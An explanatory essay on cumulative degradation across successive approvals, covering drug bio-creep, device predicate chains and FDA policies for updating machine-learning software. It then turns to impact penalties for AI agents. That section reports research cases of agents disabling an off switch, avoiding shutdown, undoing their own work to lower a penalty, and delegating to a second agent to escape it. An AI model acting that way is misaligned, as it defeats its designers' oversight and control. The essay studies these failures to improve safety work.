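Medical regulators often approve a product that may be slightly worse than the one it replaces. A new antibiotic might be safer than the old one or easier to take, and many patients would give up a little effectiveness for that. To show that the loss is small, the maker runs a non-inferiority trial, which compares the new drug with an existing one. Companies use this design mostly when giving patients a placebo would be unethical. The non-inferiority margin is how much worse the new drug may be and still pass. It is like an adoption margin with the sign reversed, allowing a small loss instead of requiring a gain.

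Trial results are uncertain, so the whole 95% confidence interval has to stay within the margin. Suppose the margin is 2 percentage points and the new drug's cure rate is 0.5 points lower than the old one's. If the interval runs from 1.7 points worse to 0.7 points better, the drug passes. A smaller trial with the same estimate might give an interval from 2.5 points worse to 1.5 points better, and the drug would fail.

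### Why the margin does not protect a series

If each new drug may be slightly worse than the one it replaces, the losses can add up over successive approvals. Suppose drug A's cure rate is 10 percentage points higher than a placebo's. With a margin of 2 points, drug B can replace it with an 8-point advantage, then C with 6, D with 4, E with 2 and F with 0. Drug F is no better than the placebo, but none of the five trials included a placebo, so none would have revealed this. Statisticians call this process bio-creep, and later papers often cite Fleming's *Current issues in non-inferiority trials* (2007) for the term.

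A regulator could instead require each new drug to keep at least half of its comparator's effect. Over five replacements, the benefit could then fall from 10 points to 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.6 and 0.3. It would never reach zero, but few doctors would consider a benefit of 0.3 points worthwhile.

The series from A to F is possible but extremely unlikely if each company runs only one trial. A drug that is exactly 2 points worse than its comparator passes only 2.5% of the time, so the chance of five such passes in a row is about one in 100 million. A drug that is 1 point worse passes much more often, about 37% of the time if the trials are large enough that a drug as good as its comparator passes 90% of the time. If companies kept submitting drugs 1 point worse than the latest standard, it would take about 27 trials on average to lose all 10 points, compared with about 200 for drugs 2 points worse.

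### How often bio-creep happens

The speed of bio-creep therefore depends on which drugs companies submit and which comparators they use. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated thousands of series of trials to see which conditions matter. Each series began with a placebo trial of a good drug. Patients on the placebo had the outcome the drug was meant to prevent at 1.5 times the rate of patients on the drug. Ten non-inferiority trials followed, in which each new drug had to keep at least half of its comparator's effect. The comparator was usually the approved drug with the highest estimated effect, so a new drug approved with a lower estimate did not become the next comparator.

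They called a drug ineffective if the ratio was 1.10 or less, and harmful if it was below 1. The table gives the highest rates they found across trial sizes and populations of new drugs.

| Conditions | Series that approved an ineffective drug | Series that approved a harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
| Each drug's effect stays constant | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Share of patients who can benefit varies at random | 13.3% | 3.1% |
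| Share of patients who can benefit falls steadily | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| Share falls steadily, and analysts ignore uncertainty about the comparator | 48% | 36% |

Most settings with constant effects had rates below 1%. Rates were higher when the comparator no longer worked as well as it had in its own trial. This could happen if patients who respond well to existing drugs stop volunteering for research. A new drug then looks as good as its comparator because neither helps the remaining patients much. Larger trials cut the worst rate for ineffective drugs from 6.0% to 1.0% when effects were constant, but only from 16.3% to 10.2% when the share of suitable patients was falling.

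The risk of approving an ineffective drug was also higher when new drugs got worse along with the current standard. In one setting with a falling share of suitable patients, no series approved an ineffective drug when the new drugs came from the same population throughout, but 23% did when companies developed drugs that were typically a little worse than the current standard.

The US Government Accountability Office's *New Drug Approval* (2010) offers some reassurance. The office, which conducts audits for Congress, reviewed 175 applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for new kinds of drug between 2002 and 2009. The FDA had approved 18 of them on the basis of non-inferiority trials, most often with a margin of 10%. The auditors found "no evidence of biocreep". FDA officials told them that later trials would probably keep the same comparator unless the newer drug had proved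 superior to it, so the baseline would change only when a better drug became the comparator.

However, some of the comparators had themselves been approved by comparison with another drug. GAO also acknowledged that nobody can tell whether bio-creep has occurred without testing the new drugs against a placebo. Its review is therefore better evidence that the FDA took precautions than that drugs remained effective. The FDA became stricter during the same period, advising companies that non-inferiority trials might not be able to show that a drug works for sinusitis or ear infections, which often clear up without treatment.

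Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined the margins in 174 trials from medical journals and trial registers. They estimated what share of the treatments that passed would be worse than their comparators by any amount. If 69% of the treatments entering such trials were worse, 52% of those that passed would also be worse. If only half of the entrants were worse, the share among those that passed would be 36%. The margins therefore filter out some inferior treatments, but the share of inferior treatments among those that pass depends heavily on what companies choose to test.

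The more optimistic assumption may be closer to the truth. In an earlier study of registered trials, *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, Beryl and Vach (2011) found that new treatments were on average slightly better than their comparators. They concluded that a general decline was "not imminent", though individual treatments could still be worse.

Poorly run trials make it easier for weak drugs to pass. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting a drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Switching makes the two groups more alike, which helps a drugmaker trying to show little difference between them. *A victim of its own progress*, an article about migraine drugs, recommends basing margins at least partly on the comparator's original placebo trials, so that a later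 head-to-head result is not the only reference.

### Medical devices and their ancestors

The same problem arises with devices, sometimes with wider margins. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, warns of bio-creep when companies test each generation of stents or artificial valves only against the previous one. In some of those trials, a new device could have passed with more than 1.5 times the comparator's rate of bad outcomes, even though it had no clear advantage to make up for them.

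Many devices in the United States reach the market without a trial of this kind. Under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company can get a device cleared by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, but their technology may differ if the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety. Most applications contain no clinical data. The predicate may have been cleared in the same way, so a chain of comparisons can lead back to a device sold before 1976, when Congress introduced the system.

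Device clearance has no numerical margin, so nobody can calculate how much worse a device might be after ten clearances. The company also chooses the predicate, the existing device with which the new one is compared. In 2018 the FDA said nearly a fifth of clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old. An old predicate can limit drift by skipping the generations in between, but it can also mean comparing a new device with one that doctors no longer consider good enough.

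**A metal-on-metal hip.** Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced one such chain, that of the ASR XL, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013. The ASR XL is an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. The FDA had cleared it without a clinical trial. Its maker, DePuy, recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after British data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years. About 93,000 people worldwide had received one.

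The three researchers traced the hip's ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades. It led back to metal-on-metal hips from before 1976 that surgeons had largely abandoned because of their high failure rates.

But the case is an imperfect example of cumulative drift. If the early hips were already poor, the chain did not start from a good device that slowly got worse. Later research also attributed much of the wear to the ASR's unusually shallow cup, so that one design decision may have mattered more than the number of steps before it. The case shows more clearly that a failed device can remain a valid predicate for later devices. In 2016 the FDA ended this route for metal-on-metal total hips by making them go through full premarket approval, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

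Diana Zuckerman and colleagues reported in 2011 that 71% of the 113 most serious device recalls between 2005 and 2009 involved devices cleared under 510(k), while 19% involved devices with full premarket approval. These shares do not show that a cleared device is more likely to fail, because far more devices go through 510(k). Kushal Kadakia and colleagues provided better evidence of inherited problems in 2023. Devices based on predicates with the most serious type of recall were about six times as likely to have such a recall themselves, though some of the difference may arise because some kinds of device are riskier than others.

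Defenders of the system point out that serious recalls are rare. The law professor Ralph Hall found that more than 99.5% of 510(k) submissions did not lead to a serious recall between 2005 and 2009. Many recalls result from manufacturing faults, which a trial before sale would not have found. A full trial for every new screw or catheter would be expensive and delay useful improvements.

This is a good argument against treating the hip as typical, but weaker evidence against drift, because a device that works slightly less well than its predecessor will seldom cause a recall. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, recommended replacing the 510(k) system. It held that equivalence to an earlier device could not establish that a new one was safe and effective, though it did not say that the devices on sale were unsafe.

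### Rules for approving software updates

Software can change much faster than hip implants. A company that sells a program for reading medical scans might retrain it every month as new data arrive. In *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) compared automatic rules for deciding which updates to release.

They judged each version by its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. They counted an update as acceptable if it was no more than a set margin worse on either measure and better on at least one. They then drew an acceptability graph, in which every possible version is a point and an arrow runs from one version to another if the second is an acceptable update to the first.

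A series of approved updates can lead to a version that could not have been approved as a single update to the original. ContaCT, a program that flags possible blocked arteries in brain scans, had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89%. Suppose the margin is 5 points, and each update makes one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, with the measure that gets worse alternating from one update to the next.

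| Updates | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.00% | 89.00% |
| 1 | 84.50% | 90.25% |
| 2 | 85.75% | 87.75% |
| 8 | 82.00% | 84.00% |
| 20 | 74.50% | 76.50% |

Each update is acceptable compared with the version just before it, but after only two updates, the program is worse on both measures than the original. The second update would not have been acceptable as a direct replacement for the original, because it improves neither measure.

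Feng and colleagues first considered two simple policies. "Reset" tests each update against the latest approved version, and "Baseline" tests it against the first. Reset allows the slide in the table. Baseline would stop that slide, but it could still allow a large drop after an improvement. If ContaCT improved to 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, Baseline would still accept an update that lowered them to 88% and 90%, because that version beats the original.

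The two stricter policies compare each update with every version approved so far. If every test result is correct, neither measure can fall more than 5 points below the best level reached by any approved version, and no approved update can be worse than an earlier approved version on both measures.

Tests are sometimes wrong, so a company that submits enough updates will eventually get a bad one approved. The first strict policy, BAC ("bad approval count"), limits the expected number of bad approvals in a moving window of time. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 over 15 time points. Each new proposal uses some of this allowance, and that share becomes available again once the proposal's tests fall outside the window. The policy tests each update against the oldest approved version first and stops as soon as the update fails, so it needs no extra correction for multiple tests within each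 proposal.

The second strict policy, BABR, allows more testing when a version proves better than the previous benchmark on every measure. That version then becomes the new benchmark. If every approval allowed more testing, a company could easily exploit the policy by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable replacements for the other.

### How the policies performed

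Feng and colleagues tested the policies in five sets of simulations, with a margin of 0.05 on both measures. In the first, the updates got steadily worse, as in the ContaCT example. In the second, they improved for 15 time points, then declined and improved in alternating spells of ten time points. The table gives average final sensitivity for these two tests and for one with large improvements, from an earlier version of the paper, *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). Specificity followed almost the same pattern.

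| Policy | Steady decline | Decline and improvement | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 80.3% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 80.1% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 80.2% |

Under steady decline, Reset lost about 7 points of sensitivity, while both strict policies lost about 1. Baseline also did well because the first version was the best one available. When quality rose and fell, Baseline approved 43 versions on average and let much of the earlier improvement disappear. Reset did best in this case, slightly ahead of the strict policies, because it required less evidence before accepting a good update. The choice of policy therefore depends on how likely a company is to submit a long run of slightly worse versions.

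Strict testing can also slow improvement. In the test with large improvements, each proposal was 4 points better than the latest approved version on both measures. The paper reports that the final versions under BABR and Reset differed by 4% on average. The earlier version of the paper contains the same statement, but its table shows both policies finishing at 80.2%. Averaged over the whole run, sensitivity was 75.7% under BABR and 77.1% under Reset. On those figures, the main drawback was delay, which can still matter to patients who use the program in the meantime.

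When a company simply retrained its model on a growing set of data, the delay mattered less. A strict policy might miss a small improvement, but later versions improved enough in total to pass. All the updating policies finished with a sensitivity of 95% or 96%.

The strict policies failed when the relative quality of the versions kept changing. In the last simulation, every proposed update was worse on average than the current version, but its performance moved in a cycle and sometimes looked better. BAC finished with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% if the program had never been updated. Testing against every earlier version gives little protection if the test data come from a period that no longer resembles the present. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), treats this as the main gap in the earlier work,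 whose guarantees require the data to come from the same distribution throughout.

The simulations assume that the company can find out which patients were really sick, but a cancer test may change which patients doctors investigate. The strict policies also cannot control errors forever without making useful updates very hard to approve. Feng and colleagues therefore suggested automatic approval between more thorough expert reviews every couple of years.

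### The FDA's change control plans

When this research began, the FDA normally approved only "locked" software, which does not change with use. The agency's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, suggested letting companies agree on some changes with the agency in advance. These might include retraining a program on new scans, accepting images from another make of scanner or extending its use to a new group of patients. Companies would specify the changes and how they would check them, but the paper did not settle which statistical rule they should use.

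The agency then supported research on that question. FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software* describes a project with the University of California San Francisco that started in December 2020. One aim was to protect programs against declining performance as medical practice and patients change. Another was to approve a series of updates using the same test dataset, since collecting new data for every minor change may be impractical. But when a dataset is reused, developers may gradually fit their updates to it without improving the program for new patients.

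In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve predetermined change control plans. A company submits its plan with the device, and if the FDA approves both, the company can make the listed changes without a new application. In its final guidance for AI software, first issued in December 2024, the FDA asks companies for a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects.

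This assessment covers accumulated changes. For each change, the company has to compare the device with that change to the unmodified device. It also has to explain how the changes affect one another and describe their combined effect. But the guidance sets no general numerical limit on total change, and it does not require companies to test each update against every earlier approved version. The company also writes the assessment before making the changes, so its estimate of their combined effect is partly a forecast.

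The 2022 law also prevents these updates from changing the baseline for other devices. If a competitor uses the program as a predicate, the FDA must compare the competitor's device with the version it originally reviewed, without any later changes made under the plan.

For changes outside a plan, the FDA's 2017 guidance asks companies to compare the modified device with the version the agency most recently cleared, even if they have released other versions since. Suppose a 5-point loss of sensitivity requires a new application, and each update loses 2 points. The company could release the first two updates without applying, but the third would bring the total loss to 6 points and require an application. If the FDA cleared that version, the company would compare its next update with it, and the earlier 6-point loss would no longer count.

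## Baselines, offsetting and delayed effects in AI impact penalties

The FDA compares some software updates with the original device and others with the version it last cleared. Designers of AI agents also have to choose a baseline, for programs that may take thousands of small actions without anyone approving each one. They have studied this choice in tiny simulated worlds, where it is easy to see which behaviour each baseline produces.

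These agents learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as they can. Designers usually remember to reward the task and forget almost everything else, so an agent rewarded for crossing a room quickly will walk through a vase that stands in its way. An impact penalty charges the agent for the changes it causes, which saves the designers from listing every object it should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as:

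r(sₜ, aₜ) − β × d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward, which depends on the state s and the action a, s′ is the baseline state, d is the actual state's deviation from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With a suitable β, the agent walks around the vase because the detour reduces its reward only slightly. It still breaks eggs if its task is to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty. A ban on all irreversible changes would also rule out making the omelette.

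### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the designers switched the agent on. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its last action.

Suppose an agent has worked in an office for a month. It moved a filing cabinet on the first day and has just switched off a lamp. Between those two actions, a plant died of natural causes. In the starting state, the cabinet is in its old place, the lamp is on and the plant is alive. Under the inaction baseline, the plant is dead but the cabinet has not moved. Under the stepwise baseline, the plant is dead and the cabinet is in its new place, so only the lamp differs from the current state. The starting state is therefore a fixed baseline, while the stepwise baseline moves as the agent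 acts. The inaction baseline changes over time, but the agent's actions cannot affect it.

### Measuring the deviation

A simple measure of deviation is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. If the quickest route from state x to state y takes N steps, the reachability of y from x is R(x; y) = γᴺ, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If there is no route, reachability is zero. The deviation could then be 1 − R(s; s′), but this reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that had broken one vase would receive no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more.

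Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead. It takes every possible state x, asks how much harder x is to reach from the current state than from the baseline, and averages the losses over all |S| states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Three vases that can each be intact or broken give eight possible states. With γ = 1 and all three vases intact, the agent can reach all eight. Breaking one vase makes four states unreachable, a deviation of 0.5, and breaking all three makes seven unreachable, a deviation of 0.875.

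The penalty is thus 0.5 for the first vase, 0.25 for the second and 0.125 for the third, because each loss leaves fewer possibilities to lose. But when privacy or coastal marsh is being lost, most people care most about the last of it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, which could correct this, but someone would have to supply the weights.

Attainable utility, the main alternative, comes from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. It takes a set of K other reward functions and asks how much the agent could earn under each one if it tried. Averaged over the set, the deviation is:

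d(s; s′) = (1/K) × Σ |Vᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)|

where Vᵢ(s) is the most the agent could earn under function i from state s. The functions need not have anything to do with the task. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that five were enough to prevent a side effect in one of their tests, presumably because breaking something useful interferes with many goals at once.

This measure counts gains as well as losses. If it counted only losses, an agent about to be shut down would receive no penalty for disabling its off switch, because doing so would increase what it could achieve later.

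### The sushi belt and the vase belt

In one of Krakovna's test worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer while the agent tries to reach a goal square. If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty applies to the agent even when the customer eats the sushi. The agent therefore takes the dish off the belt on its way to the goal, which researchers call interference.

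The inaction baseline solves that problem, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. It fails when the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent is penalized at every step the vase stays intact. Suppose the reward is 50, the penalty is 2 per step and 16 steps remain. Leaving the vase safe brings a total penalty of 32. If the agent instead collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt, it loses only a few points before the vase breaks. This is called offsetting, where an agent undoes the effects of its own earlier action so that the final state looks closer to the baseline.

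Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a single penalty for lifting the vase, at the same moment as it collects the reward. The safe vase then becomes part of the baseline and adds no further penalty.

The table shows what agents did under relative reachability with γ = 0.99. In the third test, the agent had to push a box out of its way without wedging it in a corner.

| Test | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
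|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi belt | Takes the dish | Leaves the dish | Leaves the dish |
| Vase belt | Saves the vase | Saves it, then puts it back | Saves the vase |
| Box | Avoids the corner | Avoids the corner | Avoids the corner |

An agent with no penalty pushed the box into the corner, so the penalty was useful in that case. But on the two belts, a penalty with the wrong baseline was worse than no penalty. The agent with the wrong baseline scored zero, while the agent with no penalty scored 0.8 and 0.98 out of 1.

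Some details depended on the measure. For example, relative reachability with γ = 1 penalizes only irreversible changes, so lifting the vase adds no penalty and the agent has nothing to offset.

Turner and colleagues ran five similar tests. The only agent that passed all of them had a stepwise baseline, a measure that counted both gains and losses, and some ability to look ahead. The same agent blocked a pallet that was on its way to someone when its baseline was the starting state, and put the vase back on the belt when it used the inaction baseline.

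The two teams' results differed on one point. With the starting-state baseline, Turner's agent disabled its off switch, while Krakovna's left it alone. The weight of the penalty may explain the difference, since Krakovna's team chose the best weight for each test and Turner's agent also behaved well once the weight was high enough. By 2019, stepwise inaction looked like the best of the three baselines. But the evidence came from grid worlds of a few squares, and Krakovna's agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing.

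### Effects that arrive later

If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. When it hits the ground, doing nothing for that step would not have saved it, so the broken vase is part of the stepwise baseline and the agent is never penalized for it.

Inaction rollouts account for delayed effects by using a model of the world to simulate two futures, one from the actual state and one from the baseline state, with the agent doing nothing in both. If the agent has just dropped a vase, the vase breaks in the first future but not in the second, so the penalty applies at the moment of the drop. Turner's team compared the two futures at a single later time, which misses anything that happens afterward. Krakovna's team compared them at every later step, giving less weight to distant ones.

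Rollouts are not enough when the task itself causes the delayed effect. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to leave a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Suppose a broken vase counts for 10 and everything else for 0.

| Baseline and measure | Total if it leaves the door open | Total if it closes the door |
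|---|---|---|
| Stepwise with rollouts, losses only | 10 | 10 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, gains and losses | 10 | 20 |
| Inaction, one comparison at the end | 10 | 0 |

The agent receives a penalty of 10 for the vase as soon as it opens the door, because the rollout simulates it doing nothing afterwards. Closing the door does not cancel this penalty. If the measure also counts gains, the agent receives a second penalty for saving the vase, because that is another deviation from what would happen by default.

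The same problem arises when an agent has accelerated a car towards a red light and will hit a pedestrian if it does nothing now. The agent was already penalised for the predicted collision when it accelerated, so a penalty measured against doing nothing now gives it no reason to brake. The inaction baseline does give it a reason, because the pedestrian would have crossed safely if the car had never set off.

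### The trade-off between delayed effects and offsetting

Krakovna argued in 2020 that these cases have a common cause. The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting by not counting the effects of the agent's earlier actions, which also removes any reason to clean them up. Putting the vase back on the belt undoes the purpose of the task, while closing the door undoes a side effect, but the penalty counts both as a return to the baseline.

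Her preferred solution was to return to the inaction baseline, allow offsetting in general, and design the task reward so that offsetting doesn't undo the purpose of the task. In the belt example, the agent would get a reward for every step the vase stays safe instead of 50 points for lifting it. With a reward of 3 points a step and a penalty of 2, the agent no longer gains by putting the vase back.

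Where designers can't change the reward in this way, she suggested restarting the inaction baseline from the current state each time the agent earns a task reward. The agent would still have a reason to close the door on its way to the shop, because it would not yet have received the task reward. This approach is less attractive for cumulative drift. Over a hundred completed tasks, the baseline would restart a hundred times, and each new baseline would include any minor damage left over from earlier tasks.

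In their 2021 review *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans object to rewarding the agent for the completed state. A reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its work may also make it ignore the side effects of keeping that work in place. Many tasks have no clear moment of completion, and an agent that receives reward for as long as it runs has a new reason to avoid shutdown. They would prefer to use a causal diagram of the task to identify the effects that follow from the goal, so that the agent preserves those and can undo the rest. They leave open how to draw such a diagram for tasks without a single goal.

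In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) suggest that whether an agent should undo a change depends partly on how much time has passed. A robot that opens a door on the way to buy groceries should close it within minutes. Reversing a change made long ago could do serious harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on it.

### Why finer slicing does not lower a summed penalty

A step cap forbids any action whose deviation from a stepwise baseline exceeds a set size, but it lets the total deviation keep growing. If designers instead penalize every deviation from that baseline and add up the penalties, the agent gains nothing by splitting a large change into small ones.

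Alexander Turner worked this out in his 2018 proposal *Towards a New Impact Measure*. Take a plan to open a door, cross a room and sit down. The agent compares doing nothing with opening the door, then opening the door with opening it and crossing the room, and finally that with the whole plan. In each case it imagines waiting out the rest of the time and asks how well it could then pursue some other goal. Write Q₀ for the answer after doing nothing, and Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃ for the answers after one, two and three actions. By the triangle inequality:

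|Q₁ − Q₀| + |Q₂ − Q₁| + |Q₃ − Q₂| ≥ |Q₃ − Q₀|

If the plan lowers Q from 100 to 90, a single action incurs a penalty of 10, and ten actions that each lower Q by 1 incur the same total. A route that goes down to 85 and back up to 90 incurs 20. Dividing the steps further may raise the sum but cannot lower it. The right-hand side is the deviation from a world in which the agent did nothing, so the sum limits displacement from the inaction baseline even though most of the individual comparisons use a later baseline. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) later proved that a closely related measure of distance between states obeys the triangle inequality.

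The 2018 proposal also turns the sum into a firm limit. The designers allow the agent a certain number of units of impact, where one unit is the impact of making one paperclip. The task is worth at most 1, doing nothing carries no penalty, and using the whole allowance carries a penalty of 1. A plan that exceeds the allowance therefore cannot score higher than doing nothing.

This works only if the agent keeps track of how much of its allowance it has already used. Suppose each press of a button uses a fifth of the allowance and might not achieve the task. No single plan would include more than five presses, but an agent that made a new plan after each failed press could keep pressing forever. Turner's remedy was to count past penalties whenever the agent considers acting again.

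However, the account resets at the end of each epoch, a fixed period much longer than any plan. With an allowance of 100 paperclips' worth of impact per epoch, an agent could use 5,000 over 50 epochs, much as a company can keep buying rivals under Australia's three-year window. Turner also noted that an agent could cheat by delaying an effect until the epoch is over. The 2019 version has a milder problem because the agent discounts later penalties. With a discount factor of 0.9 per period, ten penalties of 0.1 spread over ten periods count as 0.65 in total instead of 1, although late rewards also count for less.

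Adding up the steps penalizes path length, so a change and its reversal together incur twice the penalty of the change alone. *All's Well That Ends Well* (Naiff and Goel, 2022) proves that a penalty can instead depend only on the agent's final impact. The penalty at each step is the discounted new distance from the baseline minus the old distance, and in the sum everything cancels except the final distance. Splitting a change into small steps still doesn't lower the total, and the agent can close a door it opened without penalty. But it can also undo its achievements without penalty, so offsetting becomes a problem again.

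### Armstrong's objections

Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote an early paper on low-impact AI in 2017, argued that impact penalties make agents time-inconsistent, meaning that an agent would accept a loss now to restrict its own later choices. In his example, a robot has to walk to a blue button, and the penalty depends on how easily the robot could press a red one.

Suppose the red button is worth 0.9ⁿ to a robot n squares away. The direct route takes eight moves, starting 7 squares from the button, passing within 3 and ending 7 squares away again. The button's value rises from 0.48 to 0.73 and falls back, so the robot is penalized about 0.50 for a walk that changes nothing overall. If it could first disable its own ability to press the button for 15 turns, the button's value would drop to 0.19, for a single penalty of 0.29. It could then walk past with no further penalty, because the waiting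 time, not the distance, would determine how soon it could press the button. Disabling this ability would reduce the total penalty by 0.21, even though the robot never intended to press the button.

Armstrong found the same problem with all three baselines. One reply was that the inconsistency appears only because the model omits the disabling action. If the model includes it, the robot plans to use it, and its present and future choices agree. This resolves the inconsistency but not the objection that the robot can reduce its penalty in a way its designers never intended. Another reply was that some self-restriction is desirable, because designers want agents that finish their tasks without gaining general power.

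His second objection seems more serious. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong considers an agent that builds a second agent to do its work. The first agent then does nothing at every step, so the actual state always equals the stepwise baseline and the penalty falls to zero. The penalty doesn't apply to the second agent. A legislature could do something similar by passing one short law that lets a ministry make its own rules. A step cap on bills would not cover those rules.

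A reply to the post pointed out that rollouts would catch many such cases, because a model that simulates the future includes the second agent's actions. The designers could even include a reward function that rewards any state other than the one before the second agent existed. Armstrong answered that the penalty for creating the second agent must be larger than the penalty for the alternatives, not merely above zero. Designers have to set the penalty low enough for the agent to do something useful, and building a helper that can finely control its effects might incur a smaller penalty than any safe way of doing the task.

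The choice of measure also affects whether a second agent can get around an impact penalty. Naiff and Goel conclude that a second agent can get around a rule against increasing one's own abilities, but not a rule against reducing them. A second agent makes no difference to a measure based on facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, as long as the measure compares the outcome with a world where the first agent never acted. Such a measure needs a very long list of facts, and someone has to decide which ones matter.

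### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use much the same baselines. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses stepwise inaction because it doesn't penalize a single action repeatedly or penalize inaction at all. Turner gave the same reasons in 2019. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes harm instead of general impact. It subtracts β times the harm rate from an action's outcome, and measures harm against a reference action that the designers choose or take from an existing policy. Under this penalty, surgery with a good expected outcome might still score lower than a less invasive treatment because of its complications.

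*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that attainable utility preservation and the future-task method protect the agent's own options. The paper proposes a limit on harm to the people the agent affects, and lets the agent pursue its objective only within that limit.

Much of the research on agents built on language models now focuses on single actions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes POLAR, a 2026 safeguard that blocks calls to outside software if their effects are hard to reverse. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) adds that even reading something can be irreversible, if reading it prevents a change the agent needs to make later. Recent evaluations had treated unnecessary reads as wasted effort at worst.

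A check on each call will stop an agent from wiping a disk, but it may not stop a long series of small deletions. Each deletion could be reversible while a backup exists, and the backup could then expire without the agent doing anything. Detecting this kind of loss takes both a forecast of delayed effects and a record of earlier steps.

### What the baselines mean for a country

Suppose a country spent 8% of national income on pensions in 2000. Without new laws, longer lives would have raised this to 11% by 2030, but a series of reforms raised it to 13%. The latest reform added 0.1 percentage points.

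| Baseline | Equivalent for the country | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The country under the law book of 2000, as it was then | 5 points |
| Inaction | The country in 2030 if it had adopted nothing since 2000 | 2 points |
| Stepwise inaction | Today's status quo, without the latest reform | 0.1 points |

Each baseline has its own problem. If spending is measured from 2000, the government is held responsible for 3 points that come from ageing, and the easiest way to remove them is to cut pensions, which is interference. The inaction baseline leaves out ageing but counts the 2 points that reformers added deliberately, so it favours repealing a reform that did what its supporters wanted. Under the stepwise baseline, the latest 0.1-point increase looks unremarkable, as does each of the nineteen similar reforms before it.

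If officials compared only the text of the laws, the starting-state and inaction baselines would be mostly the same, since laws seldom change by themselves. The baselines also matched in Krakovna's box test, because nothing moved unless the agent moved it. They differ once officials measure effects on people.

A decision market also uses a stepwise comparison, but its prices allow for what the institution is likely to do next. Lindner and colleagues recommend something similar for AI, because a rollout that assumes an agent does nothing after jumping ignores its ability to prepare to land. If traders expect a later vote to prevent a harm that the first vote would otherwise cause, they need not price the first vote as though that harm will happen.

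The analogy with AI is weakest where the country has to estimate the inaction baseline. A gridworld agent can run a simulator, but nobody can rerun thirty years of a country's history without legislation, so the 11% in the example would be open to dispute. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic world, even trivial actions can lead to a very different future. Estimates of what would have happened therefore become less reliable as the baseline gets older.

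Doing nothing may also be harmful. Krakovna and colleagues note that a driver who does nothing on a winding road will crash, so the stepwise baseline would not penalize an agent for spilling coffee in the car. A legislature whose annual budget is about to expire is in much the same position, because almost any budget looks harmless compared with a government that can't pay its staff.

Turner and colleagues observe that each baseline also rests on an assumption about how good conditions arise. The starting-state baseline rests on the assumption that someone had already arranged the world well, and the inaction baseline on the assumption that events would have turned out well if the agent had done nothing. Stepwise inaction relies on people continuing to adjust in response to what the agent does, which is unsafe to assume where small changes go unnoticed or are hard to reverse.

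These measures need changing for a government. If attainable utility covered only what the state could do, it would count linking the state's databases as a gain in ability and omit the privacy that citizens lose. An agent also incurs the penalty for its own actions, while a minister may get the credit for a reform and leave office before anyone adds up the effects. Even so, an institution could use Turner's sum without a simulator by recording the estimated effect of each approved change and adding it to a running total that the next government inherits.

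## Cumulative budgets

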